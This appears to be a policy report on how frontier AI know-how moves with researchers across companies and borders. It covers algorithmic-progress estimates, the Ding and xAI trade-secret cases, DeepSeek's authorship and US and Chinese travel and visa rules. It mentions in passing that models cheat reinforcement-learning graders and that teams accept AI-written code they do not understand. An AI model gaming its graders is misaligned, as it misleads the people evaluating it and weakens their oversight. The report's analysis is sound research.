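A frontier AI company's capability, like that of Iran's nuclear programme, is partly in documents and partly in people's heads. But much more of it is in the model weights, which anyone with enough chips can use. Staff matter mainly for building the next model, and how much a former employee's knowledge helps a recipient do that depends on how far behind the recipient is.

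To build a model, developers collect and clean data, choose an architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model) and decide how big the model should be. They then do the main training run, called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Most developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. They also have to evaluate the model and serve it (run it for large numbers of users).

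| Stage | What developers publish | What sits in code, data or weights | What staff know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | General methods of filtering, and full datasets for a few open models | Datasets, filters and programs that generate synthetic data | Which sources and mixtures helped, and which looked good only in small tests |
| Architecture and scaling | Most components, and the whole design of open-weight models | Model code and results of scaling experiments | Which ideas stop working in larger models, and what to try next |
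| Large training runs | Some accounts of faults and hardware failures | Software for running the chips, logs and saved copies of the model | How to tell a harmless fluctuation from a bug, and when to restart |
| Reinforcement learning | The main algorithms and a few failed attempts | Tasks, graders and practice environments | Which tasks teach general skills, and how models cheat the graders |
| Evaluation | Public benchmarks and headline scores | Private tests and full results | Which scores predict that a model will be useful |
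| Serving | Many techniques and much open-source software | The company's own serving code, and the weights | How to balance speed, cost and quality for real users |

### What staff know that the files leave out

Work on data is unglamorous but often has the most impact, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. A company can store its datasets and the programs that filtered them, but those files may not explain why staff rejected a source that had looked promising.

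Much knowledge about model architecture is public. BestHub's *System Engineering Behind Billions of Parameters* summarises open reports from seven leading laboratories, which cover model design, training methods and the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with size. Engineers can also work out the design of any open-weight model from its files. Outsiders find it harder to learn which published ideas fail in bigger models, because testing them takes a lot of compute.

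Large training runs involve a lot of troubleshooting. In a 2025 video about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff described several apparently unrelated faults that they eventually traced to one bug in a standard software function. In the same year Hugging Face, which hosts open models, described restarting the training of a small model after a trillion tokens (fragments of text) because a bug had made it perform worse than expected. Both accounts are public, so these two lessons can spread without anyone changing jobs, but the skill of noticing early that a run is going wrong is harder to write down.

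The GPT-4.5 team also estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4 using OpenAI's current software and past results. GPT-4's original credits list hundreds of people. If the estimate is right, much of the skill GPT-4 once required is now in the company's code, and a small group that left without the code would find the job much harder.

Developers have published the main algorithms for reinforcement learning and occasionally their failures. In its 2025 paper on the R1 reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported little success with rewarding individual steps of reasoning or with a search method like those in game-playing programs. But companies keep most of their tasks and graders private. Building them can involve tedious software work such as copying existing websites, and AI companies have outsourced much of it, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL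 for Science*. Contractors therefore have some of the know-how, as they did at URENCO.

A company can forbid departing employees to disclose particular results, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law do not stop researchers from taking methods and general insights to their next job. Li, an analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), calls this knowledge the "tacit layer" and expects it to stop moving if fewer people cross borders.

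No single employee knows everything in the table. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that frontier organisations constantly lose operational understanding because senior staff leave so often. These companies have still kept producing better models, so they can evidently replace most of what one person takes away. A recipient that hires one former employee gets only part of the knowledge, as Britain did from each scientist who came home from Los Alamos.

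### What is a few months' lead worth?

The value of a leaver's methods has an upper limit that depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose better methods divide the training compute needed for a given performance by g every year. If the leaver's methods are t months ahead of the recipient's, adopting them is equivalent to having at most g^(t/12) times as much compute. With g = 3, the limit for a six-month lead is about 1.7 times, so a company with 10,000 chips could at most train a model that would otherwise have taken about 17,000. With g = 6, the limit for the same lead is about 2.4 times.

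The answer depends heavily on g, which nobody can measure directly. A widely used estimate of about 3 comes from research on models released up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar estimates, including a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper uses scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then fits the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from three families of Llama models, which were used because models within a family differ in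 size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

This figure is very uncertain. One Llama family alone would give about 4 and another about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues got about 9 when they tracked the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable models. They also had to assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

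The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher figures because it measures how quickly other developers catch up. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability. Between 2023 and 2025 that amount fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another.

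Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the benchmark paper, thought the method was unreliable because its results for different levels of capability ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. He also argued that two inefficient models had driven the result, but withdrew this objection after the author reran the analysis without them. He agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, and predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

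The catch-up figures probably overstate the value of a departing employee, because some of the catching up comes from distillation. A company can train its model on a stronger model's answers without hiring anybody. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of 10 for g, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The formula gives these results for a range of values.

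| g | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead | Value of a 12-month lead | Lead that would offset a tenfold shortage of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2× | 1.4× | 2× | 40 months |
| 3 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 3× | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.6× | 2.4× | 6× | 15 months |
| 10 | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× | 12 months |
| 16 | 2× | 4× | 16× | 10 months |

Some Chinese companies do face a shortage on that scale. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Its author doubts that copying innovations from frontier companies through new staff, gossip or public clues can make up for a tenfold gap. The formula supports this doubt, since g would have to be 100 for a six-month lead to offset a tenfold gap.

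The formula works best for a recipient that would soon have found or copied the same methods anyway. A country with no experience of large training runs might need years to do so on its own, just as Union Carbide thought a non-industrial country could not build a centrifuge plant without outside help. A leaver could in principle be worth much more to such a country, but the country would also have fewer people able to use what the leaver knew.

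### Failed experiments, publication and scale

The formula counts only the compute for a final training run, which is a small part of what a developer spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Much of the rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A former employee who remembers which experiments failed can help the recipient avoid repeating them.

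That saving cannot exceed what the recipient would have spent catching up on its own. Z.ai, for example, spent $216 million on research and development compute in a year. Six months of that spending, excluding final runs, comes to about $95 million. The real saving would be smaller, because Z.ai would still have to test the methods on its own data and chips.

If knowledge from the frontier could replace most experiments, companies behind the frontier should be able to spend a much larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is similar. Three companies are too few to settle this, though even MiniMax evidently does a lot of experimenting.

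Publication makes a departing employee less valuable to the recipient by shortening the former employer's lead. If papers have already given the recipient half of the progress, a six-month lead is effectively three months. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI had published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. They concluded that efficiency gains were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies. According to The Information, frontier companies were still cutting back on publication in June 2026.

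Pilz and colleagues' conclusion is probably too strong now, because developers of open models publish a good deal and outsiders can reconstruct some of the rest. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months. They knew from o1 that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort.

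The recipient's compute also matters, because some methods save more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that multi-query attention, another well-known change to the architecture, saved almost no compute in training.

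Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated their results to much larger models. They attributed 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI cautions that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, because the experiments used only very small models. If the extrapolation is right, someone who leaves a large company may bring methods that do little for a small one, while a recipient with as many chips as their old employer could get the full benefit.

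Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the better balance between model size and training data in 2022. An employee who left later could have added only practical experience to what was already public. This may not hold for recent methods, because companies now publish less.

Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text. An employee who leaves a company can remember how it made its data, but whoever receives that knowledge would have to make the data again unless the employee also copied the files.

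### How AI know-how differs from nuclear know-how

AI know-how ages much faster than centrifuge know-how. A lead of t months is worth at most g^((t−s)/12) after s months, because the recipient would have been learning in the meantime. With g = 6, if a leaver with a six-month lead spent three months finding colleagues and rebuilding tools, their knowledge would be worth 1.6 times as much compute instead of 2.4. What Zippe remembered about centrifuges was still well ahead of Western research a year after his release, and Khan's network was still selling Libya a 1970s centrifuge design more than twenty years later.

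Some AI knowledge lasts longer than the formula implies. Someone who can design a cheap experiment or find out why a run failed can apply that skill to methods invented after they left. A recipient may also keep part of its lead if its own researchers build on what the leaver brought. But memories of failures can become misleading, since an idea that failed in one model may work in a larger one.

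Old know-how also loses value for different reasons in the two fields. A bomb of 1945 design can still destroy a city, but a state that wants one still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium. In AI, everyone needs fewer chips over time to reach a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the requirement falls threefold each year, a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will become widely available in less than a year. Someone who left a frontier company two years ago may still know how to build a dangerous model, but by now many other people can build it too.

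Both kinds of know-how need expensive inputs to be useful. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But many companies can buy or rent chips, while weapons material has no open market. AI know-how can also replace some of the chips, and g measures this effect. A skilled bomb designer can reduce the amount of plutonium a weapon needs, but not by a factor of three every year.

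Copied files are much more useful in AI than in the nuclear case, because model weights are ready to run, while Pakistan still needed years of work to use Khan's drawings. Somebody who wants a current model would therefore gain far more by stealing its weights than by hiring someone who helped make it. Training code is harder to reuse than weights because it depends on the company's own chips, networks and internal tools, and a former employee could help a thief understand it.

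AI developers also find out sooner whether they have succeeded. They can often try an idea on a small model within days, and a full training run takes perhaps three months. South Africa waited two years for enriched uranium after its first bomb was otherwise complete. Quick results make it easier for an AI company to learn by trial and error, so it has less need of a teacher. But a small test may not predict how a method performs at scale, and a developer can tune a model to a benchmark without making it much more useful. An experienced colleague helps most when early results are misleading in ways like these.

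### When models do much of the research

Models now do a lot of the work that staff used to learn from. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude also writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) for every human workday.

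OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, also states the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI hopes to have one by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For now, it claims to have an automated "research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

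These figures warrant some caution because they come from the companies themselves. In its September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate how much of the work those models led. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research, since a person may describe in one sentence an idea that takes thousands of lines to implement. People still set the overall direction at both companies.

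If the trend continues, human know-how may matter less. Engineers learned to run large training jobs by running them, and someone who hands that work to an agent has less chance to learn. Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's warning that teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand". Someone who left such a team would have less to pass on than someone who had written the code. More of the practical lessons would be explicit knowledge, recorded in the agents' code, instructions and logs, which a thief can copy.

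A recipient could also use a publicly available model instead of hiring a specialist, if developers release models that are good enough. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear view, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep these models internal, an employee who relied on one might be unable to do much of the same work after leaving.

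The opposite argument is that a few people will each direct much more of the work. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except choose the direction. Anthropic also reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so human decisions often hold up the work. Somebody who directs hundreds of agents may see far more of a programme than a specialist in one component, and would know which directions had failed. Division of labour limited what each British scientist took home from Los Alamos, but it would offer much less protection in this case. The recipient would also need fewer skilled people to work with the newcomer, because its own agents could write the code and run the experiments.

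Automation could also raise g. If methods improved twice as fast, a g of 3 would become 9, and a six-month lead would be equivalent to having 3 times as much compute, rather than 1.7 times. But the lead would also shrink faster, to 1.7 times within three months.

The two arguments apply to different people. Engineers who mainly carry out other people's plans will probably have less knowledge to take with them if they leave, while the few who choose what to try may have more, provided they go somewhere with comparable models and enough chips. That could change if agents also begin to choose what to try, which Pistillo and colleagues think may happen soon. Even senior staff might then know less about how the next model works than someone could learn from the company's files.

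## Has frontier AI know-how already moved with people?

AI researchers carry know-how between companies and countries all the time, nearly always legally. Most have never held a security clearance, and companies routinely hire them from rivals. It is much harder to show that a particular researcher's arrival made the next model better than to show that the researcher moved.

### Microsoft Research Asia

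AI's closest equivalent so far to the Argonne school is Microsoft Research Asia, a company laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft opened it under a different name in November 1998 to hire graduates of Chinese universities, many of whom would otherwise have gone abroad to do research. The laboratory also took many student interns and published much of its work.

Many of Microsoft Research Asia's staff went on to senior positions at Chinese technology companies. Wang Jian left for Alibaba in 2008 and built its cloud computing business. Zhang Yaqin, who had directed the laboratory, became president of the search company Baidu. Tang Xiaoou, who had led a computer vision group there, co-founded SenseTime, known for facial recognition. In 2023, two alumni started companies to train large language models. Kai-Fu Lee, the laboratory's first director, founded 01.AI, and Jiang Daxin founded StepFun.

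The laboratory's best-known result is the residual network, or ResNet, which four of its researchers published in 2015. ResNet lets signals skip past some layers of a neural network, which made it possible to train much deeper networks, and today's language models use the same technique. Kaiming He, the lead author, went to Facebook. Sun Jian and Zhang Xiangyu joined Megvii, a Chinese competitor of SenseTime, and Ren Shaoqing co-founded a Chinese self-driving company. Megvii gained two excellent researchers but no secret, because anyone could read the paper.

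Microsoft's Beijing laboratory is closer to Dubna than to URENCO. It probably sped up the growth of China's AI industry, because its staff could do first-rate research without leaving Beijing. Some of them would otherwise have learned to do such research at American universities, and more of them might then have stayed in America. Microsoft later became more careful about what the laboratory's staff could access. When the company had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, it reportedly kept its researchers in China out of the small teams that could use the model.

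### Senior staff who joined Chinese companies

People who moved more recently had worked on systems that their employers did not publish. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, left early in 2025 to lead language-model research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In June ByteDance released Doubao 1.6, a new version of its main model. But the previous version, released in January before Wu arrived, was already competitive.

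Yao Shunyu's move to Tencent is better documented. At OpenAI he worked on Operator and Deep Research, two early products in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. He joined Tencent in December 2025 as chief AI scientist and now runs its Hunyuan language models, according to a conversation translated in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026). Tencent released a preview of a new model, Hy3, in April 2026 and the full version in July.

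He rebuilt Tencent's training framework soon after he arrived, according to 김 (2026), in *텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개*, a South Korean newspaper report. 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, a Chinese business newspaper report, adds that he discarded much of the training data as useless, put more effort into the quality of the rest, and turned the team's attention from public rankings to users. How to choose which data to discard is the kind of thing that staff know and files may not explain.

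Even so, nobody outside Tencent can tell how much of Hy3's improvement came from Yao. Tencent set up new departments for AI infrastructure and data the month he joined, and it used more computing power for reinforcement learning in the final version than in the preview. Models across the field were also improving. The Standard's *Tencent’s Hunyuan releases Hy3, available on WorkBuddy and more* repeats Tencent's own claim that Hy3 performs like flagship models two to five times its size.

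In the June conversation, Yao said that the methods had become highly mature and that good problems to apply them to were now harder to find, which was a big reason he chose a company with as many products as Tencent. He does not describe his contribution as a set of methods. He may well believe what he said, but anyone who has left OpenAI for a competitor also has a good legal reason not to say publicly that he brought its methods along.

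A second former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, followed Yao to Tencent. The company confirmed in July 2026 that Tian had recently joined to work on models that handle images as well as text. By September he was head of its multimodal models, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). Tencent released Hy3 the same week it confirmed his arrival, so he can't have contributed much to it. Tian and Yao had worked together before. One senior hire can evidently help an employer find others, much as the leaders who left Yugoslavia's nuclear institutes drew others after them.

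More than 30 AI researchers left the United States for China in a year, according to Index.vn's summary of a Financial Times report. The number is small, but it matters less than who left. The researchers include Zhou Hao, whom Alibaba recruited, and Roger Jiang, who left OpenAI to start a robotics company in Shenzhen.

People have also moved from Chinese AI companies to American ones. According to NetEase, Qiao Siyuan moved from Google DeepMind to ByteDance with Wu in 2025, then left for Meta within months. He would have taken anything useful he learned at ByteDance with him.

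### Files taken and knowledge remembered

Linwei Ding's case, the clearest example of an employee taking AI secrets for use in China, involved copied files. Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he uploaded confidential documents to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment and over 1,000 in a later one. They said he avoided detection by pasting the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDFs.

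The documents in the Linwei Ding case described the hardware and software used to train large models, but nobody accused him of taking model weights. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the documents covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either. During one of his trips to China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Libya's unopened boxes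 of centrifuge parts are a reason to doubt that replication would be that simple. There is no public evidence that Zhisuan ever built such a system.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. He applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, after the copying.

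The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, which was still above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, a total of five Chinese entities according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

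American prosecutors had much more success against Ding than the Dutch had against A.Q. Khan, largely because Ding was still in California and his uploads had left a record. If he had gone to China with only what he remembered, prosecutors would probably have had no case. He could not have remembered 2,000 pages of specifications, but after four years at Google he must have known a lot about how its systems worked.

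The other well-known lawsuit involves two American companies. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok model. It alleged that in July, soon after selling about $7 million of his shares and accepting a job at OpenAI, he copied confidential files to a personal device and then deleted records to hide it. xAI also said that he admitted taking files when it confronted him. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI and ordered him to hand over his devices and accounts.

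xAI then sued OpenAI too, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. The same judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it said too little about anything OpenAI itself had done, though she allowed xAI to amend it. It is one thing to show that an employee took files and another to show that the new employer asked for them or used them.

A judge can order someone to return or delete files, but can only limit the use of what they remember by temporarily barring them from certain work, as the September order did. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who leaves without copying anything can usually start at a rival the following week.

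### Who built DeepSeek's models?

DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model startled American investors in January 2025 and raised the question of whether its creators had trained in the United States. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) looked up the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public database of research publications. It found past or present institutions for 201 of the 223 researchers. Of these 201, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

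In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two later papers, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known institutions, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, and 80 had some American affiliation.

These counts are good evidence that a company can build strong models mainly with people who trained in its own country. They do not support the stronger claim in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* that DeepSeek's team was "entirely educated in China". The people who did most of the work may have had more foreign experience than the rest. DeepSeek's papers list data annotators and business staff as authors as well as researchers, and only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had careers entirely in China.

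However, the database seems to have confused some of the authors with other people. It lists American institutions for them that include a children's hospital, a drug company and a charity for infants. It records several moves between China and the United States for Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who is not known to have studied or worked in America. It also places Daya Guo, a main author of the R1 paper, at Microsoft's laboratory in Britain, although he did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Such mistakes are easy to make with Chinese names in Roman letters. In 2025, for example, two researchers called Shunyu Yao were working at American frontier companies, and only one of them went to Tencent.

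Errors of this sort add foreign institutions to the records of people who were never there, so the true share of wholly Chinese careers may be higher than 53.5 per cent. Two other problems inflate the figure. OpenAlex's career histories are based on publications, so they would miss someone who took a master's degree abroad and published nothing there. And a researcher whom Microsoft trained in Beijing would normally count as having stayed in China, though the laboratory was American.

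Zegart and Johnston are more worried about the authors who did go abroad, most of whom came back. The update reports that 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. An American university can learn almost nothing from this figure about how many of its Chinese students will go home, because the study began with people who had worked for a Chinese company. Using it to predict that would be the same mistake as judging the Argonne school by the share of new nuclear powers that had sent people there.

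DeepSeek's staff also had access to foreign knowledge without leaving China. They could read American papers, and the design of the company's first language model largely followed that of Llama, which Meta had published.

### Where researchers study and stay

Measuring how many Chinese researchers go home requires starting with those who went abroad. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were in other countries. Sheehan told KrASIA (*Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*) that the result was "honestly quite surprising", given how much pressure the researchers had been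 under for the previous six years.

The ten who left for China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI companies, whose Kimi models became some of the best that anyone can download. A low return rate, in this case ten per cent, can still include highly influential people. Zinberg made the same point about emigrating Soviet weapons scientists.

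A sample of people who were in the United States in 2019 also cannot show what younger researchers are doing, and many younger researchers no longer go there. The table gives The Economist's figures for researchers at NeurIPS. The 2022 share of Chinese researchers comes from the earlier study that Sheehan and Zhuang built on.

| Conference | Researchers who began in China | Share of these who stayed in China |
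|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | about a third |
| 2022 | nearly half | 58% |
| 2025 | half | 68% |

Among those who had gone abroad, the share who came back also rose, from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. That is well above the ten per cent Sheehan and Zhuang found, but they followed established researchers who already had American jobs, while the conference figures include new people every year.

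The Economist warns that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field, because Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers now work at companies that publish little. The people with the most secret know-how are therefore the least likely to appear in the data. The limited evidence about them suggests that American companies still rely heavily on Chinese staff. When Meta set up a new "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, a leaked list described half of its researchers as coming from China.

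Fewer AI researchers are also moving to the United States. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the number has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017 and by 80 per cent in the past year alone, though more still arrive than leave. If both figures are right, about half of the decline since 2017 came in that one year. The share of engineering students at Tsinghua University in Beijing who apply for American doctorates has also dropped, from 50 per cent to 20 per cent since the pandemic, according to Index.vn's summary of the Financial Times report.

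### China's exit controls

China now treats its leading AI staff much as the Soviet Union and Russia treated people with weapons secrets. The authorities began by advising leading AI executives in March 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States, out of concern about leaks, theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

By May 2026, some AI specialists at private companies in China needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, says the rule covers founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China has long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent academics and leaders of state-owned companies in this way, but applying the restrictions to private companies is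 new. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. The number of people on the list is not public.

The dispute over Manus added to the government's worries. Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing investigated, reportedly barred two of its co-founders from leaving China, and ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. Marina Zhang (2026), writing for the University of Technology Sydney, interprets the order as a warning to Chinese entrepreneurs that they can no longer freely combine Chinese talent with American money, even through Singapore. Bloomberg's sources said the travel restrictions were not necessarily connected to the Manus dispute.

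New Chinese rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens whom the authorities consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, adds that the bans can apply to people who break technology export rules or take part in illegal activities overseas, and that the breadth of the rules worries analysts. An engineer who plans to describe her work to a foreign employer might reasonably wonder whether the rules apply to her.

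Later that month, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the husbands, wives and children of some AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips. People are more likely to come back if their families stay behind, so requiring approval for relatives makes the original restriction harder to evade. The Dutch had no such hold over A.Q. Khan, who took his family with him when he left the Netherlands.

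### American visa and export rules

The United States has done more to restrict who comes than to stop people from leaving. Since 2020 it has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but three months later President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The government has required student visa applicants to make their social media accounts public for vetting since June 2025, and it extended the requirement to skilled workers that December.

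In September 2025 a presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for twelve months, on new petitions for the H-1B visa, the main route for skilled foreign workers. RIETI's *China in Transition* predicts that the fee will hurt start-ups, universities and research institutions most. Officials later explained that it does not apply to people already in the country who change from a student visa. An AI company could therefore hire a Chinese Stanford graduate who is in the US on a student visa without paying the fee, but would have to pay it to bring the same person from Beijing.

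U.S. export rules don't deal directly with what a researcher learns at an American AI company. They have concentrated on advanced chips and the technology for making them, and the deemed-export rules cover some of that technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of files containing the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. A foreign researcher who has learned how to carry out a large training run at an American company can generally take a job at home and use that experience there.

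### What the restrictions cost

A talented engineer in China now has a reason to emigrate before becoming important enough to appear on the government's list. Bloomberg warned in May that engineers with international ambitions might have to choose between staying and going abroad earlier in their careers. China would permanently lose those who left, but they would take less know-how with them, because someone who leaves at 23 has not yet seen how a frontier model is made.

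The restrictions could also deter people from coming back. Many already give up pay to return, since technology companies in Silicon Valley often pay two or three times as much as those in China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. Now a researcher who takes a senior job in Beijing may need permission to visit a former colleague in California, and so may the researcher's children. Nobody has counted how many people have decided against returning because of the controls, which are too recent to show up in the figures on returns. Chinese companies are also paying more to keep the people they have. ByteDance has offered its AI staff special stock options, and Semafor mentions a robotics start-up that advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist.

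American policy has similar drawbacks. Sheehan and Zhuang describe years of visa delays and a series of high-profile prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the government. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) argues that openness to foreign talent has been the main strength of the American system and that recent policies have reduced that openness. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019.

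The United States has driven out a valuable scientist before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. They kept him in the country for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. The delay failed for much the same reason as with Zippe: China had no missile industry in 1955, so even old knowledge was a great help.

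The two governments' restrictions will probably affect younger people most. Li, the analyst who spoke of a "tacit layer", expects leading researchers and founders to still have enough money and connections to cross borders, but expects students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs to find it harder, according to *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*. China's list is an exception because it targets the people at the top. American visa rules mostly affect people at the start of their careers, who have the least know-how to pass on. Judging by the 87 researchers who stayed, they are also likely to remain in the United States if it lets them in.

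## What would staff learn in joint AI laboratories, fellowships and training programmes?

Visa rules and exit bans slow the movement of AI researchers, but many plans for international cooperation would encourage it. These plans include joint laboratories, shared safety projects and training schemes in which people from several countries would work with advanced models and then often return home. The knowledge they took with them would depend on the job they had done. A clause about "capacity building" could cover both an official who learns to use a chatbot and an engineer who helps to train one.

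### What exists and what is only a proposal

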